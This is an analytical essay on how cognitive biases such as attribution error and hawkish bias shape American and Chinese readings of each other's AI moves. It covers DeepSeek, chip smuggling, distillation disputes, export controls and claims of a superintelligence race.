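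Other remedies have done no better. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fears feed the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. However, a reminder in a questionnaire is a weak treatment, and reading that offensive and defensive weapons differ is not equivalent to being able to see the difference.

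Abbe therefore recommends what she calls perspective seeking, which means looking for information that could prove an analyst's picture of the rival wrong. Analysts who only imagine the rival's view may reproduce what they already believe.

### Fitting new evidence to an existing image

In his 1976 book, Jervis argued that decision-makers tend to interpret new information in ways that fit their existing beliefs and current policy. Abbe recounts one of his examples, in which American officials took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south during a 1967 truce as evidence of continued aggressive intent. The United States was sending more troops and supplies at the same time, but the officials did not acknowledge that Hanoi could interpret this the same way.

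American officials can interpret China's decisions to release or withhold AI models in ways that fit what they already believe about its motives, so they can follow the news for a year without changing their minds. An official who believes that China seeks dominance can see a free Chinese model as an attempt to make the world dependent on Chinese technology, and a secret model as preparation for a surprise. A colleague who thinks China is frightened can see the free model as a bid for customers who distrust American suppliers, and the secret one as protection from sabotage.

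Some fitting of evidence to an existing image of a rival is unavoidable. Nobody can interpret a press release from a Chinese laboratory without prior beliefs about Chinese laboratories, and someone whose beliefs rest on good evidence should not abandon them over one ambiguous report. This fitting becomes a bias when no evidence would change the image.

The habit may take different forms in the two countries. In the studies Abbe reviews, Americans have a stronger need for consistency between their beliefs and their actions. They also tend to expect a trend to continue, while Chinese participants more often predict that it will change direction. After several years of rapid Chinese chip production, an American analyst might thus expect the trend to continue, while a Chinese analyst might be readier to expect an American investment boom to reverse. These examples go far beyond the laboratory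 findings, and professional forecasters on both sides have training that the participants lacked.

### Seeing one plan behind many actors

Jervis also observed that governments tend to see a rival as more centralized and disciplined than it is. They know how much confusion and infighting goes into their own decisions but see only the results of the rival's decisions, so accidents and local initiatives look to them like parts of a plan.

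Suppose in one month an American company announces a data center, the Commerce Department tightens a chip rule and a senator gives a speech about winning the AI race. A Chinese analyst could read these as a coordinated campaign, though the company wants customers, the department has been drafting its rule for a year and the senator faces an election. An American analyst could likewise see a coordinated campaign in a model release by Alibaba, a new Huawei chip and a provincial subsidy. An analyst alarmed by the apparent plan will also tend to count the three events as separate evidence of motive, even though three results of a single decision would not be separate evidence.

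Rivals' actions are sometimes coordinated. Kot argues that Chinese firms increasingly answer closely to the state, and where companies do, an outsider has some reason to look for a common purpose. The evidence for Jervis's claim that states tend to overestimate their rivals' coordination comes mostly from diplomatic history, where a determined reader can find examples of both overestimating and underestimating it.

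### Reading concessions as forced and hostility as chosen

Jervis argued that governments tend to credit their own pressure when a rival does what they want, and to blame the rival's nature when it does something unwelcome. Malle's meta-analysis offers some support from outside politics. The actor–observer asymmetry vanished on average, but people explained others' bad conduct by character more than they did their own, and the pattern reversed for good conduct.

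An American official might attribute China's restraint to outside pressure and its hostile moves to its intentions. If China slowed its largest training runs, this official would conclude that export controls were working and should be tightened. If China accelerated, the official would still want tighter controls, now because China seemed bent on dominance. A Chinese official with the same habit could attribute a relaxation of American controls to lobbying by chip companies, and any new restriction to a wish to hold China down. Any of these explanations might be correct in a given case, since lobbying and export controls do have effects. But an official who always reasons this way can never learn that the rival is willing to cooperate.

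Reactive devaluation is a related bias, the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. Kahneman and Renshon (2007), in *Why Hawks Win*, cite an experiment in which Israeli Jews judged an actual Israeli peace plan less favorably when they believed Palestinians had written it.

### Do these biases favor hawks?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that four decades of research had uncovered. They reported that all the biases favored hawks, because they lead people to exaggerate an adversary's hostility, misjudge how the adversary sees them, expect too much from fighting and resist concessions they should make.

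Kahneman and Renshon's 2009 chapter *Hawkish Biases* lists attribution error, reactive devaluation and overconfidence. It describes a war game in which people from the Cambridge, Massachusetts, area ranked themselves against the other players before making choices over six rounds. Those who expected to do best were more likely to attack without provocation. Similarly, a government that overrates its chance of winning an AI race would see less reason to negotiate.

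Another bias is a preference for risk when every option looks like a loss. Offered a choice between losing $890 for certain and a 90% chance of losing $1,000, most people take the gamble, even though its expected loss is larger, at $900. Leaders who believe their country is falling behind in AI could face a similar choice. They might choose a dangerous acceleration with a small chance of regaining the lead over an agreement that locked in a modest disadvantage.

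Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that hawks are sometimes right, and British policy toward Hitler shows that misperception can also produce concessions. Their list of biases may also be one-sided because of how they sorted it. Wishful thinking helps hawks when it is about a war, but it would help doves when it is about an adversary's intentions.

Governments mostly make foreign policy in groups, so *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether group discussion reduces individual bias. Its three large experiments covered reactive devaluation, risk-taking in the face of losses, and intentionality bias, which is the tendency to assume that others act on purpose. Groups were just as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals. More diverse groups showed similar bias and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.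 Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that groups may be as likely as individuals to push policy in a hawkish direction (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022).

Groups may also be slower to revise a first impression. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues asked people to judge an adversary's resolve, alone or in a group, and then gave them new information. Groups began with higher estimates and changed them less. The smaller change could partly be arithmetic. Evidence that halves the odds lowers a belief of 0.50 to 0.33 but a belief of 0.80 only to 0.67, so people who start high can give the evidence the same weight and still change their estimates less. The study also asked about resolve rather than motives, and a state can be resolute out of fear as well as ambition.

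Which advisers take part does seem to matter. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) examined 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 officials was. Conflictual decisions became more likely as hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers controlled for the president's own leanings. Merely convening a committee would thus do little to give a president less biased advice on China's AI program, though the choice of members could change the outcome.

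### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Different parts of one government can also reach different conclusions about a rival's motives because they look at different evidence. Keren Yarhi-Milo calls this the selective attention thesis in her 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary*. She compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged intentions in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration facing Mikhail Gorbachev.

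Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side. Chamberlain gave great weight to his conversations with Hitler, and Reagan to his with Gorbachev. Leaders also focused on the indicators that mattered under their existing theories, which helps explain why Carter's advisers Zbigniew Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance interpreted the same Soviet conduct differently. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and training to count. Neither group quite fit theories of signaling, which predict that observers will give most weight to actions that would require too much sacrifice from an insincere state.

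If the thesis holds for AI, an intelligence agency would judge China's aims from chips, power and satellite photographs. These indicators are ambiguous about motive, so the agency could measure China's capability precisely and still know little about its aims. A president would rely on impressions from a summit conversation or an acquaintance with a technology executive. Such impressions can be right, as Reagan's largely were, but a skilled deceiver can create false ones. More data would not settle a disagreement between the agency and the president if each kept discounting the other's kind of evidence.

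### When distrust is a sound inference

The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser reply to the psychologists that states can come to distrust each other even when they reason well. In a 1997 article on game theory and the spiral model, Kydd modeled a spiral in which both sides update their beliefs correctly. Each state knows whether it is greedy or frightened, but not which the other is. If greedy states are somewhat more likely to arm than frightened ones, a state that sees its rival arm should become more suspicious, even if the rival is frightened.

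In the earlier data center example, each build made even the sensible first observer slightly more suspicious. If the rival is in fact harmless and has an 80% chance of building, the observer's belief that it seeks dominance still falls on average, but only from 0.300 to about 0.296. Correct reasoning moves beliefs toward the truth on average, but very slowly when the evidence is this poor. Kydd also concluded, in line with the deterrence model, that if beliefs tend toward the truth, long-lasting distrust is itself some evidence that the rival deserves it. He judged that American mistrust of the Soviet Union was probably justified.

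*Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) describes how a state may enlarge its army to gain an extra margin of safety, and a rival that considers the increase excessive may mistake the motive for greed. Glaser's example is the Obama administration's pivot to Asia, which shifted priority toward the region as China's conventional forces grew. Even a rational rival can make this mistake, because it cannot see how unsafe the first state feels and so cannot know how large a margin fear alone would justify. Judging motives is harder still with AI, because nobody has established how much compute a state needs to be safe.

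Laboratory evidence partly supports both camps. Yoder and Haynes had people play a game based on Kydd's rational model. Players cooperated more when they received signals of benign intent, as the model predicts, but less than fully rational players would have. The shortfall might reflect bias or a sensible doubt about whether the other player understood the game.

Comparing how people react to the same act by different countries does not easily separate bias from inference. If Americans dislike an AI treaty more when China proposes it, they may be devaluing it unfairly, but they may also reason that China would propose only terms that favored China. A better test changes something that, unlike authorship, carries no information about the rival, because a careful reasoner's estimate should then stay the same.

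Two recent studies examine closely related biases. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that quick, intuitive thinking leads people toward the deterrence model and slower thought toward diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure. Time pressure gives people no new information about an adversary, so if it makes them more willing to retaliate, the change comes from how they think. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that feeling their own state is powerful makes people rely more on intuition and so see greater threats. It draws on experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and the documents of American officials in the Cold War. If this finding is right, awareness of their country's lead in compute could make American officials more fearful, even though the lead itself should reassure them.

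Real power changes a state's situation, so the experiments are better evidence of bias here than the documents are. Neither study shows that intuitive judgments are less accurate. Rathbun and his co-authors suggest that standing firm became intuitive because it solved problems our ancestors faced, and that intuition may be right against a real aggressor.

Analysts can test their own beliefs for consistency. An analyst's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. If news of a large Chinese training run would raise their estimate of the probability that China seeks dominance, then news that no such run took place must lower it, at least a little. An analyst who would treat both as signs of ambition is making an error, whatever China's motives are. Agencies could check for this error by having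 analysts write down beforehand what they would expect from a frightened China and from an ambitious one, then seeing whether the analysts changed those expectations after the event.

An analyst could pass this test by being perfectly consistent and still be wrong about how frightened states behave. The only way to correct that mistake is to check many predictions against outcomes, and there have been few great-power rivalries to learn from.

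### From survey respondents to officials

Almost all the experiments used students or members of the public, who have never had to decide anything about China. Political scientists have often dismissed such evidence for that reason. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared 162 pairs of results from political elites and ordinary people given the same experimental treatments, and found that scholars had overstated the differences between the two groups. Elites and the public do hold different opinions on foreign policy, but in surveys covering 43 years, many of those gaps reflected the kinds of people who become elites more than any expertise they had gained.

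Expertise does not prevent stereotyping. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the American public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They misjudged their own compatriots despite having plenty of polling on them, and they have much less evidence about the Chinese leadership.

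It is therefore reasonable to expect officials to show the same biases in the same direction. The size of the effect in an actual decision is much less certain. A survey experiment lasts minutes, while an intelligence assessment may take months and pass through several reviewers with access to classified information. Elites who answer surveys are also rarely the few people who make these decisions, and those few may differ from other elites.

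Career concerns can also affect how officials describe a rival's motives. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, conducted more than 50 interviews and surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals. They found more varied views on China than talk of a Washington consensus would suggest, but many participants described groupthink or "hawkflation", and roughly a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. An analyst who privately thinks China is frightened might still write that it is ambitious, and training in how to avoid attribution error would not prevent this.

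The experiments also concerned essays, peace plans, territorial disputes and military threats, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. Attribution error may be worse with AI. Jones and Harris told their students that the writer had no choice, and the students still gave the constraint too little weight. Nobody tells an official in Beijing how much of an American data center is due to customers, investors or fear of a Chinese lead. A more direct test would show officials in both countries the same planned data center and vary only what came before it, such as an export ban or a rival's larger project. If their estimates of the builder's motive hardly changed, they would be giving the situation too little weight, much as the students did.

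## How Americans have read Chinese AI moves

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled the best American ones at working through problems step by step. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and R1 made officials in Washington fear that China could catch up anyway. They have since accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using banned chips and copying American models. Enough evidence has come out to check parts of these accusations, though it is better evidence of what the companies did than of what the Chinese government wants.

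### DeepSeek's R1

R1's apparently low cost alarmed Americans as much as its quality. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model it developed into R1, cost $5.6 million, a tiny sum by American standards. The hostile reading was that DeepSeek was hiding banned chips or a much larger budget. The rival explanation was that its engineers had learned to work with fewer resources because they had little choice. They also had chips from before the restrictions. According to *DeepSeek accused of using smuggled Nvidia chips*, High-Flyer, the hedge fund that finances DeepSeek, acquired 10,000 Nvidia processors in 2021.

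Later evidence mostly supports the rival explanation for R1's hardware. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, complained to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help, Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). His letter quoted Nvidia, which had credited R1's performance to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. Nvidia had designed that chip for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips than its best products. Moolenaar meant to criticize Nvidia, but his letter implies that DeepSeek achieved R1's performance with a weakened chip through careful engineering.

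The suspicion about DeepSeek's budget is better founded. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models. The figure also excluded earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek's own technical report explained that it covered only the final training run. Anyone who took it as the full cost of building a frontier model misread it, whether or not DeepSeek encouraged this.

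People who wanted different policies all found support in DeepSeek's R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities but said it might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute, which is an argument for keeping the chip restrictions. The consultant Paul Triolo, who reports Clark's remarks in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, concluded instead that Chinese firms could build advanced models despite the restrictions.

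Clark and Triolo could both be right, since restrictions can slow a company without stopping it. DeepSeek's chief executive has said much the same as Clark. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, who was arguing for chip controls in a debate, quoted the executive as saying that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

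### Blackwell chips in China

The smuggling accusation is much stronger for the models that came after R1. In December 2025, the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced generation at the time. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips were first installed in data centers in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. After they passed an inspection by server companies, the equipment was reportedly dismantled and shipped to China.

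Two months later, a senior Trump administration official repeated the charge in a Reuters report, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew. Outsiders therefore could not test either of the two anonymous accounts.

In November 2026, Will DePue found a way to test whether Chinese companies had used export-controlled NVIDIA Blackwell chips. A model's training starts from random values that depend partly on the hardware that generates them, and traces of those values survive in the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, DePue recovered these traces from weights that the companies had published,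 then searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, the previous generation. DePue also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for two of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The Hopper result is consistent with the account that DeepSeek built R1 on H800s, which are Hopper chips. But the H100, which Washington had barred from China, is also a Hopper chip, so the result can't show that all of DeepSeek's earlier chips were legal.

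DePue's evidence about the newer models is also limited. It identifies the kind of chip that created the initial weights, which DePue says supports, but does not prove, that the same kind did the training. It also does not show where the chips were. Chinese companies can use foreign data centers over the internet, and the Economist article *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* lists this remote access separately from smuggling among the practices that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to stop.

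At least some Blackwell hardware has reached China, however. In 2026 The Business Times reported, in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, that equipment at a data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project included a GB300 NVL72 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products. The newspaper links the site to a woman suspected of spying for Beijing. One such rack holds 72 processors, far fewer than the 10,000 that High-Flyer bought in 2021, so the discovery shows that a supply route exists but not how much hardware has passed through it.

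The American officials who suspected DeepSeek of using Blackwell chips were therefore probably right. It is less clear what this implies about China's motives. A company that needs better chips to keep its customers has a reason to buy them illegally, and its government has a reason to look away whether it fears falling behind or wants to dominate. Stockpiling before a ban is ambiguous in much the same way. Proof that Chinese intelligence had organized the purchases would be more informative because it would show that the state was directing them, but a state might also do that out of fear.

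### The distillation dispute

In distillation, developers have a stronger model, called the teacher, answer questions or demonstrate tasks, then train another model, called the student, on the results. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents to show how the practice spread from universities into industry.

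In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query.

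OpenAI and Anthropic complained early in 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were distilling their models on a large scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that the US government had made the same accusation. The security agencies' advisory in September added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In it, the agencies accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, through millions of requests. The companies allegedly used a gray market of proxies to get around American companies' restrictions on customers' locations, and spread their requests across many providers to avoid detection. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

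China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson says that distillation is a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, and that American companies have distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson attributes the accusations to American anxiety and a wish to monopolize computing power, and promises countermeasures if Washington punishes Chinese firms.

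The ministry is right about distillation, which the American agencies also call legitimate and useful. Its charge of double standards is weaker, because the Chinese models it mentions are open and, by its own description, available to companies worldwide, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Chinese officials seem to have recognized the difference in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments.

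The secrecy of the campaigns is poor evidence of what the Chinese state wants. American companies restrict access from China, so a Chinese developer that wanted to learn from their models had to disguise itself, whatever its reasons. The claim that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns is also much weaker than a claim that it ordered them. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instructions for companies to distill American models.

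### How much distillation explains

Officials and industry insiders disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each account suits its source, since the official can explain China's progress without conceding that chip restrictions have failed, and people close to Chinese companies don't want to be seen as copying.

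The advisory does little to settle this. It describes large campaigns, but the size of a campaign doesn't show how much it improved the resulting model. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 appeared. The agencies may have been counting later updates under the same names. If so, distilling those two models can explain the updates but not the release that had alarmed Washington.

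Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios. If he and the official at Chengdu are right, Chinese models should fall behind as the blocking improves, but the gap should change much less if the two insiders are right. To test this, analysts would have to separate the effect of the blocking from the effect of new chip restrictions, which may arrive at the same time.

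Whether China's progress comes from copying also affects how dangerous China looks. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A company that mainly copies can follow a leader closely but will struggle to overtake it. An official who believes that China owes its progress to copying should therefore be less afraid that China will suddenly pull ahead, unless there is separate evidence that Chinese laboratories are also making their own discoveries.

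### Use by the Chinese military

The hostile reading has held up better on military use, though Triolo disputed it in 2025. He wrote that all the companies developing China's most advanced models were civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. He also saw no evidence that Chinese firms linked to the military would consider sending sensitive data to foreign cloud services, which he said no government would allow.

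A year later, Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) drew on more than 80 papers and patents to report that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems. According to The Economist, Anthropic alleged in September that people in China's armed forces and defense companies had entered surveillance data and weapons plans into its Claude model.

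Triolo may still be right that no government would knowingly permit this. Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had routed their users to Claude to collect the exchanges as training data, so some of the military users may have thought they were using a Chinese model. Chinese security officials would have as much reason for alarm as American ones, and this does not look like the work of a closely coordinated state. But the reports do undermine the view that Chinese military researchers have stayed away from frontier AI. American officials who assumed that the Chinese army would use whatever it could get predicted its conduct better, though any army would probably do the same.

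### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Americans reading these cases often assume that China is racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work at least as well as people, or toward superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Several researchers doubt this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Rendall and colleagues, who quote this, add that neither country shows the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. They think China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

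The Economist, by contrast, wrote in September that Chinese laboratories are as focused as their American rivals on creating superintelligence. Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate the Chinese state from Chinese companies, because The Economist was describing laboratories and most of the doubters' evidence concerns the state. The same article adds that China more often frames AI as a source of economic gain, while the United States has always seen it as a possible strategic advantage.

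Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The plan concentrates on spreading AI through industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" toward it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Above all, the government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's compute. Transformer considers such control necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI.

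Chief executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion across its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree more about how to get there. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world and that enlarging language models will therefore not be enough.

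The doubters' case is weaker where they infer China's aims from its spending. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make no sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is why they focus on cheap, practical products, their restraint reflects their circumstances and could end when those change. Treating it as proof of modest aims would then be the attribution error in China's favor.

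The published plans have a similar weakness, since a government that wanted superintelligence for strategic reasons might not announce it, and one that cared mostly about growth might change its mind after seeing what the newest models could do. Ó hÉigeartaigh had drafted his chapter by May 2025, well before the series of impressive models that The Economist reports Chinese laboratories have released since April 2026. An adviser to the Chinese government told the magazine that, as a result of these releases, Beijing may no longer feel it has to demand chips in exchange for talks. Its leaders also find the danger of AI going out of control harder to ignore.

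Analysts who treat centralization as a sign of a race may soon face an ambiguous case. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told The Economist that China might be ready to create a Communist Party "leading group" on AI. The party uses such groups, often chaired by Xi Jinping, to centralize decisions across several agencies. A leading group on AI could direct a crash program. It could also solve a problem for American negotiators, who have trouble working out which of the several Chinese agencies that oversee AI they should talk to.

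On the evidence up to late 2026, several Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence, though they have much less compute than their American rivals. The state supports AI mainly for economic reasons and has not visibly organized a race. But if a Chinese company came close to superintelligence, Beijing could take control of the project, whatever its earlier plans, and it is reasonable for American officials to prepare for that.

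### Who promotes the story of a race

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War." *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces this kind of appeal through several years of lobbying. Most of the material in Transformer's account comes from that paper. One of the co-authors wrote the Transformer article and another is its editor, so the paper and the article are not independent sources.

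Some military suppliers and investors who called for more AI spending to counter China could profit from it. Scale AI and the software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more, and in the same period Scale received a $249 million contract and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay calling for a trillion-dollar buildout to beat China, then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. Transformer reports that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion.

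Other companies wanted less regulation. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website with a warning that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, and cited the need to beat it as a reason to build data centers faster and relax copyright limits on training data. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that extra speed does more for national security than oversight could do by preventing risks. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI also warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law.

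American AI companies disagree about what winning the race with China requires. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Each position matches the company's commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and Nvidia wants to sell to them. Firms can therefore use the same belief in a race to argue for opposite policies.

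Rendall and colleagues suggest that some people who promote the story believe it and that others may be deliberately inflating the threat. They compare the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign dangers. AI companies also have privileged information. When OpenAI and Anthropic first complained about distillation, only they could see the records of who had been using their models.

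The people who question the story also have interests. Beijing benefits if Americans stop worrying about its AI companies, and so do firms that sell to China. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links to Anthropic and also supported two research centers that shaped the Biden administration's chip restrictions. The article's argument seems to go against its funder's interests, which makes the article a little more credible.

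### When an interested party is right

People who fear China reply that a company can profit from a warning and still be right. In the 1930s, Germany was dangerous even though arms firms stood to gain from British rearmament. Dismissing a warning because it serves the speaker would be as careless as believing it because of the speaker's credentials.

The likelihood ratio shows how much weight to give such a warning. Suppose a military contractor would warn of a Chinese race with probability 0.95 if the race were real and 0.85 if it were not, because the warning helps sales either way. The ratio is about 1.12, so an official who put the probability of a Chinese race at 0.3 should raise it only to 0.32. Ten contractors giving the same warning would add little more evidence, since they share the same interest and read the same reports.

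An interested party's claim is more credible when others can examine the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic had obvious reasons to accuse Chinese rivals of distillation, but it later emerged that Chinese researchers had described the practice in their own papers, which they would have had little reason to do if it had not happened. DePue's analysis of weights published by DeepSeek supported an anonymous official's claim about Blackwell chips.

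The New Yorker reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The accusations that have held up concern conduct, such as which chips a company used or whose outputs it trained on. Altman's claim, like the broader story of a race, was about a plan inside the Chinese government. American companies know more than most people about what a rival laboratory can do with a given number of chips, and officials who ignored them would lose some of the best technical advice available. But the companies are in a poor position to know what the Chinese leadership intends to do with AI.

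## How Chinese observers have read American AI moves

Chinese observers of American AI can read companies' published plans, officials' speeches and investors' manifestos, so their main difficulty is deciding which Americans speak for their country. Outsiders have a harder time learning what these observers conclude. Chinese scholars publish within government limits, and editorials in state newspapers are better evidence of what Beijing wants people to think than of what its leaders believe. Papers that Chinese officials and military officers write for one another probably come closer to their private beliefs, but few foreigners see them.

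### Export controls as a signal

When the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it said China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. A few weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim, saying in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review, credits that speech with setting the stage for two years of restrictions.

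Beijing believed that Sullivan's aim was the real one. The day after the rules appeared, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi Jinping told a meeting of Chinese political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain and suppress China. Xi rarely named the United States so directly, and he was speaking to a domestic audience, which makes the remark somewhat better evidence of belief than a statement at a press conference. But state media published it, so he knew that Americans would read it.

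The United States could have written the rules because it feared Chinese weapons or because it wanted to keep China poor and weak. The rules applied to civilian as well as military buyers because American officials doubted that they could keep the two apart. To a Chinese retailer that lost its supply, a military rule looked like an attack on the economy. Sullivan's phrase more strongly suggests a wish to keep China weak, since a government worried only about weapons has less need of the largest possible lead, though a frightened state may also want a wide margin of safety.

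Later changes strengthened the Chinese reading. In October 2023, Washington changed its performance limits to cover the H800, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits, and in April 2025 Washington stopped sales of it too. The H20 is mainly useful for running existing models. According to Triolo, supporters of the controls saw it as the last chokepoint in hardware. American officials were closing loopholes, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably conclude that the limits would change whenever a company complied with them.

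The United States then relaxed some controls, but this did little to reassure Beijing. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let the H200 in, though Beijing approved some purchases later that month.

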